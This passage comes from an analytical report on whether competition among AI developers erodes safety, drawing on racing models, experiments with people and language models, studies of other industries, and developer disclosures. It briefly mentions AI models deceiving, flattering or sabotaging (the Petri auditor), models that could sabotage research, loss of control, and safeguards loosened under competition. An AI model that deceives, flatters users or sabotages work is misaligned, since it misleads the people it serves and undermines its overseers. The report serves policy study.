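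With α at 0.10, β at 0.06 and a hazard of 0.03, a firm gains less from racing in secret than from pacing as long as the lag is under about 4.8 years. At a hazard of 0.021, which is barely enough to make pacing worthwhile, the limit falls to about five months. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when firms already have little to gain from it. Above the upper boundary, firms can sustain joint pacing whatever the lag.

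Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by having an outside evaluator such as the nonprofit METR work inside the company. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so learning about a rival can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond if they see a rival break away, and the prospect of that response deters rivals from doing so.

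### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who favour racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the payoffs behind this view before arguing against it. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whether the other races (2 rather than 0) or not (4 rather than 3). The paper is mostly about nations, but companies often reason the same way.

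Whether those payoffs are right depends on how likely the racer's own AI is to cause a disaster. Suppose that success is worth 100 to whoever builds powerful AI first, that a disaster costs both sides 200, and that the loser of a successful race gets nothing. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first AI matters. One side's expected payoff is then:

| What the two sides do | 25% chance of disaster | 40% chance of disaster |
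|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 25 | −20 |
| Both build | −12.5 | −50 |
| Only the other side builds | −50 | −80 |

At 25% this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 40%, a side that builds alone does worse than if nobody had built, so each side will hold back if it is sure the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Both sides holding back is an equilibrium, as is both sides building. Fudenberg and Koh's middle region has the same structure.

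The switch comes when the chance of disaster reaches W/(W + D), where W is the value of success and D is the harm from a disaster. Here W is 100 and D is 200, so the threshold is 33%. If D were 1,900, it would be 5%. The prospect of a rival's victory does not change this threshold, which applies to a side that knows its rival is holding back. It does make holding back more frightening for a side that is unsure what its rival is doing.

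The race can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't have to be. A developer faces the dilemma if it thinks disaster is unlikely or expects to bear little of the harm. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt affects what an agreement needs to work. In a prisoner's dilemma, it needs penalties, because each side would break it even if it trusted the other. In a stag hunt, it may be enough for each side to be able to check that the other is keeping its word.

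Mistrust can still turn a stag hunt into a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but argue that such certainty is implausible and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If they are right, claiming that a race is inevitable helps to cause one.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

A developer can also rush by releasing a finished product before testing it properly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, modelled this choice of timing, leaving aside how much firms spend on safety. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. A firm can release it at once, which reveals for certain whether it is safe, or test it privately and release it one period later. A firm that releases an unsafe product incurs some liability and then withdraws it. A firm that releases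 a safe product first keeps the larger share of the market when its rival arrives.

Suppose a safe product earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it 1. Each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and testing finds every fault. A firm that releases alone without testing expects 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 in the first period, so the two firms together do best if both test. But if both products are safe, a firm that released first keeps 80% of the market instead of 50%.

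If the products' faults are unrelated, both are safe with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. The head start is then worth about 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, which is less than the 0.10 a firm loses by releasing alone. But if the rival is releasing anyway, the two firms share the market and its losses, so each loses only 0.05 by releasing, and doing so becomes worthwhile. Both firms may test or both may rush, depending on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by the fear of missing out when both rush.

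Now suppose both firms use the same technology, so that their products are either both safe, with probability 0.45, or both unsafe. The head start is then worth 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135. This exceeds 0.10, so each firm releases without testing, regardless of what the other does. Similarity increases the pressure to skip testing because a head start only matters against a rival whose product also works. This is a particular concern for AI because developers train similar kinds of models by similar methods.

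Similarity can also cause the opposite failure if tests are poor. When two products share the same faults, a firm can learn whether its own product is safe by watching its rival's release. Suppose there is a 60% chance that both products are unsafe, private tests catch three quarters of faults, and the firm that goes first gets only 60% of the market. That firm can expect to earn 0.04 over the two periods, while a rival that watches and follows can expect 0.16. If both wait and rely on their own tests, each can expect 0.07. Neither goes first, although together they would earn 0.20 if one did, compared with 0.14 if both wait.

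This waiting hurts the firms but may benefit everyone else. Choi and colleagues found that if the possible harm to society is large and the two periods count about equally, society does best when neither firm releases early. They also assumed that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. An open-weight model cannot be withdrawn once thousands of people have downloaded it, so releasing one early is a much more dangerous way to learn whether it is safe.

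In the same model, a monopolist releases at the socially best time if its liability is D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is what customers gain for each dollar of profit. If customers gain a dollar for each dollar of profit, the firm should pay for half the harm, because it receives half the benefit. With two firms, this level of liability is no longer enough, because the value of a head start can still lead both to release too soon.

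### Competition among the companies that buy AI

Most companies that use AI buy access to a developer's model and build their own product on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of competing travel agencies with AI chatbots. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations loses its agency money or damages its reputation. Both the agency and the developer that supplies the model can pay for extra safety training to prevent this. The analysis covers everyday errors like this one but not catastrophes.

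Tsoy found that the competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, and some of those sales come from its rivals. The agency counts them as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from them. With m agencies whose services are similar to a degree γ, between 0 and 1, cutting one agency's costs is worth

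(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

times as much to that agency as to the industry. For five agencies with γ = 0.5, this is 3.5/1.5, or about 2.3. An agreement among the agencies to stop competing on safety would raise their profits and make their chatbots worse.

This is the clearest theoretical case against the claim that rivalry always lowers safety investment, but it doesn't show that more rivals always bring more safety. As the number of agencies grows, each sells less and has less to gain from preventing accidents. In some cases this reduces total safety investment, including the developer's.

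The developer's own incentives are weaker. Its safety work helps every agency, but it earns money from that work only through negotiated access fees. If it has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, it receives half of what its extra safety work is worth to the agencies, so it may invest too little. The agencies would gain by paying it to do more, but because each negotiates separately, none has reason to pay for a benefit that goes to all.

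The part most relevant to frontier developers is an extension in which several of them compete to supply the agencies. This competition lowers the developers' fees but doesn't change safety investment, as long as switching suppliers is costly for the agencies. The extra safety in Tsoy's main result therefore comes from rivalry among the buyers of AI models, and the paper gives little reason to expect that rivalry among the companies that train them would also increase safety.

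### How a weak safety rule can backfire

When two companies share responsibility for a product's safety, a rule for one changes what the other does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for one use, such as medicine. A safer final product earns more revenue, which the two companies share. The paper finds that a weak minimum safety standard for the specialist alone can make the product less safe.

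In a simple version of their model, each unit of safety in the final product earns each company 2. The developer goes first and provides x units at a cost of x². The specialist then adds y units at a cost of y². With no regulation, each provides 1 unit, so the product has 2 units of safety and each company makes a profit of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 1.9, slightly below its current level of 2. The developer can then provide nothing, because the law obliges the specialist to make up the whole 1.9. The specialist's profit falls to 3.8 − 3.61 = 0.19, just enough to keep it in business, while the developer earns 3.8 at no cost. Without the rule, the specialist would still add only 1 unit if the developer provided nothing, so the developer would lose revenue.

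| Rule | Developer provides | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Final product at least 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.80 | 0.19 |
| Developer at least 1.2, final product at least 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The last row illustrates the other main finding of Laufer and colleagues, that suitable standards for both companies can raise safety and profits together. Each company wants the other to do more on safety and would do more in return, but neither can rely on the other without a rule that binds both.

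In Tsoy's model, a weak safety standard does not backfire. If the developer does less, the agencies bring safety up to the same total level, so a standard below that level changes nothing. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever the developer provides. The danger of a weak rule therefore depends on how fully the companies that adapt AI models would make up for a careless developer if no law required it. They can probably correct bad travel advice, but they would find it much harder to fix a model that conceals its objectives.

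### Which harms customers notice

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argued from the developers' recent record that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI auditor that tests in realistic conversations whether another model will deceive, flatter or sabotage. A separate model scores the results. Scores for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models improved substantially during 2025, even as the models became more capable.

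Customer demand could be part of the reason rivals compete on safety. A company that lets an AI agent work on its files doesn't want one that deletes them or lies about having finished the job, and if it can tell which of two agents is more reliable, it will pay more for that one. Racing may also help alignment research directly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they describe the argument that researchers learn more about alignment when they can study more capable models.

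The trend shows that fierce competition and better scores can occur together, but not that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart called xAI "a different story altogether", although it faced the same competition. The scores also cover only the misbehaviour that an automated auditor can bring out. Rinehart left open whether alignment can keep pace as models become more capable.

Customers can reward safety only if they notice its absence and mind it, which varies greatly with the kind of harm:

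| Harm | Would the customer notice? | Who bears most of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, lost files | Usually, and soon | The customer |
| Flattery and bad advice that pleases | Often not | The customer, and people affected by the customer's decisions |
| Help with fraud or a cyberattack | Yes, but the customer may be the attacker | Outsiders |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Perhaps not until too late | Everyone, including the developers |

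Competition should work well against the harms in the first row, which are close to those in Tsoy's model. It may increase flattery, since customers may prefer the model that agrees with them. It does little to stop models from helping with attacks, and a strict filter that sometimes refuses honest requests may even lose a developer business.

Loss of control is different, because developers have a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on customers. A disaster that ended the industry would end their own profits, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model that prospect is the only thing that holds firms back. Incentives may therefore be weakest for harms that are severe for outsiders but spare most customers and the industry itself. If criminals used an AI model to shut down a city's hospitals, most of the developer's customers would lose nothing, and the developer would still be in business. Restraint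 would then depend on the developer's conscience, its reputation, or how much of the damage a court made it pay for.

### What decides between racing and restraint

Developers' beliefs about the danger matter most. In the worked example, pacing requires every firm to believe that the hazard is at least 2% a year. Public warnings from a few chief executives are therefore weak evidence that the industry could pace itself, because the least worried developer can restart the race. Preventing this is harder with five developers than with the two modeled by Fudenberg and Koh and by Choi and colleagues.

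The value of a lead matters almost as much. If a lead only brings higher profits for a while, as OpenAI's early lead did, a developer can give some of it up without lasting harm. If AI systems soon do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up, and the market would look more like Gan's contest for a prize. Anthropic has disclosed that it may soon see AI dramatically speed up its own progress, which suggests that this could happen. Developers that expect it have a reason to race now, even if no company has yet held a lasting lead.

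Restraint also requires developers to see what their rivals are doing soon enough to respond. They can observe public releases, but an internal model may be months ahead of what customers can use. An evaluator with access to those internal models could make restraint easier to sustain if its findings reach the other developers. It would do little about harms to outsiders, because a developer may ignore those even when it knows its rivals' progress well. In an economic model, how much a developer does to prevent those harms depends mainly on the assumption about how much of the damage it expects to pay for.

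## Experiments on racing and studies of competition in other industries

Economic models of racing assume that developers work out what is best for them and then do it. People may behave differently, so researchers have tested volunteers, and more recently AI models, in a simple race game. Studies of older industries provide evidence from real markets, where some laboratories, garages and hospitals faced more rivals than others.

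### People playing an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people who played a race game online in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and in every round chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not know in advance which round would be the final one.

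Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. If both players made the same choice, each earned 1 point for Safe or 2 for Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These amounts were small compared with the prize of 100 points, worth £2, for the player who was ahead at the end. The winner then risked losing everything, while the loser kept the points from the rounds. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, and half as large for one who had chosen it half the time. Players who tied split the prize, and each ran their own risk.

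Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give the expected earnings of players who make the same choice throughout. The last column shows how often the real players chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
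| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At 10% there is no dilemma, because two players who always race earn slightly more than two who never do. At 60% and 90%, players who stick to one choice are in a stag hunt, since each does best by matching the other. Yet even at 60%, where two players who race earn less than half as much as two who don't, people chose Unsafe more than half the time. One reason may be that even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A player who chooses Unsafe once and then copies the opponent beats an always-Safe player by half a step, at little risk.

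Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main predictions, that people would play Safe more often at 90% risk than at 60%, and that a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. They added a group facing 10% risk after seeing the first results. This group played Unsafe more often, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in a regression that controls for age, sex and nationality and accounts for the links between paired players. About 69% of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two, so the groups differed in more than the risk they faced.

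### How much weight the exploratory findings bear

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the same data. Such a search can turn up real effects, but it also finds some by chance, so its results need a fresh experiment to confirm them. Their fullest regression gives these coefficients for the log-odds of an Unsafe choice:

| Predictor | Coefficient | p-value |
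|---|---|---|
| Opponent chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 | 0.002 |
| Each step ahead, when both players last chose Safe | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Change in the effect of a lead if the player last chose Unsafe | +0.466 | 0.011 |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |

The first coefficient means that a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time chooses it about 65% of the time after seeing the opponent do so. This pattern is fairly solid, since it appears in every version of the main regression and fits earlier repeated-game experiments, in which people often copy their opponent's last move. However, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

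The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is much weaker. The coefficient on a player's lead is −0.296, so a player who is behind is more likely to choose Unsafe, but only when both players chose Safe in the round before. If the player has just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the effect of a lead becomes −0.296 + 0.466 = +0.170, so players who are ahead are more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler regression that ignores the previous moves when estimating the effect of a lead finds no significant effect. The full regression also finds no significant effect if it omits the first-round choice (p = 0.113). This evidence is too weak to conclude that the developer in third place is the most dangerous.

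The experiment also can't show whether competition reduces safety, because Fernández Domingos and Han gave every participant exactly one rival under the same rules. A test would need some participants to develop the technology alone, or against four others.

The private risk also limits the lessons for AI. An Unsafe choice could make the other player lose points and the prize, but it never raised the other player's risk of losing everything. At 90% risk, a player facing a reckless opponent does well to stay half a step behind and keep the points from the rounds. A developer in second place has no such protection from a catastrophe that harms everyone. The experiment can't show whether people would race harder if part of the danger fell on others, or be more careful to avoid endangering them.

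The remaining evidence modestly supports one premise of Fudenberg and Koh's model, that rivals respond to each other's speed. If players do copy each other, one player's restraint or haste makes the same behavior more likely in the other.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) put seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic into the same race, each playing against a copy of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

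GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but different facts about the race predicted its moves. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each group's choices to see which facts best predicted the next move. The opponent's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Even for people the predictions were poor, with a balanced accuracy of 54% compared with 50% for guessing, so most of what an individual player did had little to do with the state of the race.

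People also varied far more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, while every Claude Opus 5 run followed one of just two. Claude Opus 5 responded much more strongly to risk than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%.

Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the models' prompt describing the company's executive, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the cautious end to the other raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' own taste for risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played.

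Pham and colleagues then ran races with three, four and five companies, though only with the two OpenAI models:

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
| Five | 22% | 84% |

Neither language model became steadily less safe as the number of rivals increased. But these results are a poor test of the theoretical models by Armstrong and by Gan, in which extra competitors usually add danger. Each combination of language model, risk and number of companies was tested in only ten races, and adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

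It's also unclear how well language models understand the game, since a model can make plausible moves even after losing track of who is ahead. Pham and colleagues tested a small model outside the main seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

These results are poor evidence about how firms behave, and Pham and colleagues don't present them as such. They are more useful as a warning to people who simulate AI races with language models, because one sentence about an executive's character can affect the outcome more than a large change in the level of danger.

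### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Researchers deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to study whether competition lowers the quality of the structures.

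They first predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only facts that a scientist would know before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other to solve the structures with higher predicted citations. Scientists finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the gap between the median and the 25th percentile.

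Promising proteins might also be harder to work on, which could explain the lower quality of their structures. Controlling for size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. Structural genomics consortia provided a better check because their scientists have less reason to race. These publicly funded groups aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. If difficulty explained the gap, it should have been just as large for the consortia as for other scientists, but it was considerably smaller. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate makes promising projects four months faster and lowers their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

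Structures that two teams had actually raced to finish were no worse than others, with a difference of 0.018 standard deviations that is indistinguishable from zero. This result fits less well with the claim that competition lowers quality. Hill and Stein explain that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, while the archive records only the races that happened. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the claim rests on indirect comparisons.

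Hill and Stein avoided this problem with a survey experiment that varied the fear of competition directly. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project and told half of them that another team was probably working on the same thing. Those told about a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, scoring 3.4% lower on this measure. A wider survey found similar effects in most other fields, from ecology to optics. The question was hypothetical and only 309 of about 3,000 structural biologists replied, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

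Expected competition cut the schedule by about a third but barely changed the list of precautions. An AI developer under pressure might likewise keep every test in its safety framework but spend less time on each, which would be hard for outsiders to see.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same field, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although they received less attention. Scientists therefore seem to rush even when second place is worth quite a lot. The damage from rushing was mostly repairable, since later teams redid many of the poor structures, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

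### Garages competing to pass cars

Competition can also reduce safety by pushing firms to give customers what they want. New York State requires emissions tests and licenses private garages to carry them out at a price the state sets. Drivers want to pass, and a garage that fails a car risks losing the driver's future repair work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010.

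They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates for similar cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, that means roughly one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first rival made the largest difference, though pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

Higher pass rates don't prove cheating, so Bennett and colleagues looked at cases where competition should have no effect. Some garages test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. These garages didn't become more lenient when there were other garages nearby. The rules also made cheating easier on cars built before 2001, because a mechanic could erase the stored fault codes and retest the car sooner. Each extra rival raised the pass rate for these older cars by about 0.25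 points and had almost no effect on newer ones. These comparisons make a strong case that competition led garages to pass cars that should have failed.

New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did. They had few regular customers and couldn't attract more by charging less. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, and 66 garages lost their licences as a result, but this didn't remove the effect of competition.

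Carmakers have faced similar temptations. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of on-road emissions data that found more cheating where carmakers competed more fiercely. Volkswagen had installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran.

### Competition that improved quality

Competition often makes products better. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets with more rivals kept more goods in stock, so customers were more likely to find what they came for. They also cite studies of factories and other retailers that found the opposite.

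English public hospitals are more comparable to the garages, because the government sets their prices too. Bloom, Propper, Seiler and Van Reenen found that hospitals with more rivals nearby were better managed and that more of their heart-attack patients survived. To test whether competition was the cause, they used the fact that governments avoid closing hospitals in constituencies where they fear losing votes, which leaves some areas with more hospitals for reasons unrelated to their quality. When prices are fixed, a hospital can attract more patients only by offering something better, and patients and the doctors who refer them want good care.

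| Market | What wins business or credit | Who suffers from poor quality | Price | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Being first | Later researchers | None | Faster, worse work |
| Emissions tests | A pass | Everyone who breathes the air | Fixed | More false passes |
| Car dealers, supermarkets | Goods in stock | The customer | Free | Fuller shelves |
| English hospitals | Good care | The patient | Fixed | Better care |

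Competition improved quality when the people choosing could tell good quality from bad and were themselves harmed by a bad choice. Prices were fixed both for the garages that got worse and for the hospitals that got better, so fixed prices don't determine whether competition improves quality. They push firms to compete on something other than price, and customers determine what that is. Making quality visible isn't enough either, since anyone can look up a protein structure's quality score, but scientists still rushed because the credit went to whoever finished first.

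### Where AI firms fall

Competition should help with the faults in AI products that customers notice, as with hospitals and supermarkets. Safeguards are more like emissions tests, because a customer whose request is blocked by a filter can try another company's model, much as a driver can try another garage. Competition should therefore push developers to make their safeguards more lenient, especially new developers trying to win customers.

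The race to release AI models seems most similar to the protein race. Developers can publish detailed test results and still rush a release if customers and investors reward whoever is first. The biologists' mistakes were expensive, but another team could repeat the experiment, which would not be possible after a catastrophe caused by AI.

AI developers also differ from the hospitals in that they set their own prices. They have been cutting those prices, which lets them compete for customers without improving anything. This could weaken the pressure that made hospitals better, because discounts leave less money for safety work that customers don't notice. None of these studies measures that effect.

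The number of firms may matter less than some of the race models imply. Among the New York garages, going from no rivals to one did the most harm. If AI followed the same pattern, going from five leading developers to four would change little, and only a near-monopoly would remove the competitive pressure. The garages are a loose guide to AI at best, because they risk losing customers every day and have no winner-take-all prize to compete for.

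The garages may be the most useful comparison for AI auditors. They were private inspectors whose customers chose and paid them, and competition for that business made them more lenient. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside audits of AI developers. If each developer can pick its own auditor and replace one that is too strict, auditors will have the same reason to be lenient. A government could avoid this by assigning auditors, or by paying them from a common fund so that their income doesn't depend on pleasing the company they inspect.

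## What the firms' spending, staffing and disclosures show

Bennett and colleagues could measure how competition affected emissions testing at New York's garages because the state recorded every test. Frontier developers publish no comparable record of their safety work, so it is hard to tell whether competition has reduced that work.

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international panel of experts, noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sets out the economic argument that competition discourages safety work but gives no spending figures. Later work hasn't filled the gap. Even Tsoy's analysis of safety investment is a theoretical model with no data on what firms spend.

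### What the leading developers disclose

The most direct attempt to count safety staff is a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In April 2026, the institute asked nine developers how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but didn't give their sizes. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, which could mean forty people or several hundred. Google DeepMind gave no number either. xAI didn't return the survey, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

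The survey didn't cover budgets or computing power, and there is no current figure for the share of computing power that any of the five leading American developers gives to safety. The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team that would work out how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites this in arguing that competition is driving a race to the bottom. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, safety's share would have shrunk as the company bought more chips, because the pledge covered only the computing power it already had.

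According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese business site's summary of Anthropic's October securities filing, computing and infrastructure cost the company 160% of its revenue in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. That works out at about $7.3 billion for 2025 and $7.8 billion for the following six months. These totals combine safety research with everything else, including serving customers. If safety work used the same amount of computing each month, its share of the total fell by more than half between the two periods.

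Anthropic also has conflicting incentives when it describes safety to investors. It wants to appear responsible, but they may not welcome large costs that bring in no revenue. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety.

In its survey answer, OpenAI mentioned a $25 billion commitment by its nonprofit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, to curing disease and making society more resilient to AI. The foundation said in March 2026 that it would invest at least $1 billion of it within a year. OpenAI didn't say how much would go to each area, and grants to outside groups are separate from the developer's own safety budget.

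The figures on testing time are slightly better. Two companies told the institute that the longest continuous access they had given an external evaluator before a release was more than two weeks. They could have chosen "more than three weeks" or "more than five", so the true figure was probably between two and three weeks. Some evaluators had only a few days before 2025, so access may have improved, but this compares the longest access in recent releases with the shortest in earlier ones.

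OpenAI also said that external testers finished after it had deployed the model widely inside the company. Another developer said it ran its external tests before deploying its model that widely. The order matters because a model that can break into networks or sabotage research is a risk even before public release if thousands of employees use it. No developer publishes its testing times for each release.

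### What they publish as research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 9,000 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compared with 12% of those from six leading American universities. By this measure, companies under commercial pressure gave safety more attention than academics did.

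However, the category can include work that simply makes a product more dependable. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with risks that arise in use, such as misinformation, persuasion or medical errors. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted more narrowly and found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, fewer than three a month across the three companies.

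Strauss and colleagues also found signs that companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They suggested that the lab might be holding back research for competitive reasons, and that its shift from pure research to building Gemini probably contributed. The number of published papers can therefore fall even when firms do as much safety research as before, or more.

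### Spending can double while its share halves

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion in one year, including $100 million on safety. The next year, racing against rivals, it spends $4 billion, including $200 million on safety. Without rivals, it would have spent $1.5 billion, including $150 million on safety.

| | Total spending | Safety spending | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $1.0 billion | $100 million | 10% |
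| Second year, with rivals | $4.0 billion | $200 million | 5% |
| Second year, without rivals | $1.5 billion | $150 million | 10% |

The developer can truthfully announce that it has doubled its safety spending, even though safety's share of total spending has halved. Rivalry caused both the extra $50 million and the smaller share. Whether rivalry made the developer more dangerous depends on how the need for safety work grows. The dollar amount matters more if a set of tests costs about the same for any model, but the share is the better guide if every advance in capability brings new dangers to study.

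So in this example, rivalry lowers safety investment as a share of spending but not in dollars. In practice, outsiders can't see the figures in any row of the table, and even the firms can't observe those in the last row.

Safety's share of published research also depends on what it is compared with. *Brainrot* (2026) counted papers at the leading AI conferences, from universities as well as companies. Safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025, and from 9% to 12% of all papers. But papers on generative AI rose from about 900 to 9,000 over the same period, so the ratio of safety papers to generative AI papers fell from about 2:3 to about 2:9.

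### Independent scores for safety practices

Since developers don't publish their inputs, several groups have scored their practices. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute gathered public evidence and survey answers on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing. Not every expert graded every area, and each chose how to weight the indicators within an area. The overall grade is the average of the six area grades.

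Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a more mechanical method. They divided the eight promises that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024 into 30 indicators. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

| Developer | Safety index, 2024 | Safety index, winter 2025 | Safety index, summer 2026 | White House promises, end of 2024 |
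|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 77% |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 67% |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | Did not sign |

The 2024 grades come from an article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Since then, grades have risen at the three leading developers and at Meta, while the race intensified. In the most recent half-year, grades rose at Meta, fell at OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and stayed the same at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

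OpenAI's drop from C+ to C is weak evidence of decline, because its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel. xAI's fall to an F, with a score of 0.65, is stronger evidence, though the grade is partly a penalty for not answering the survey, which xAI had answered for earlier editions.

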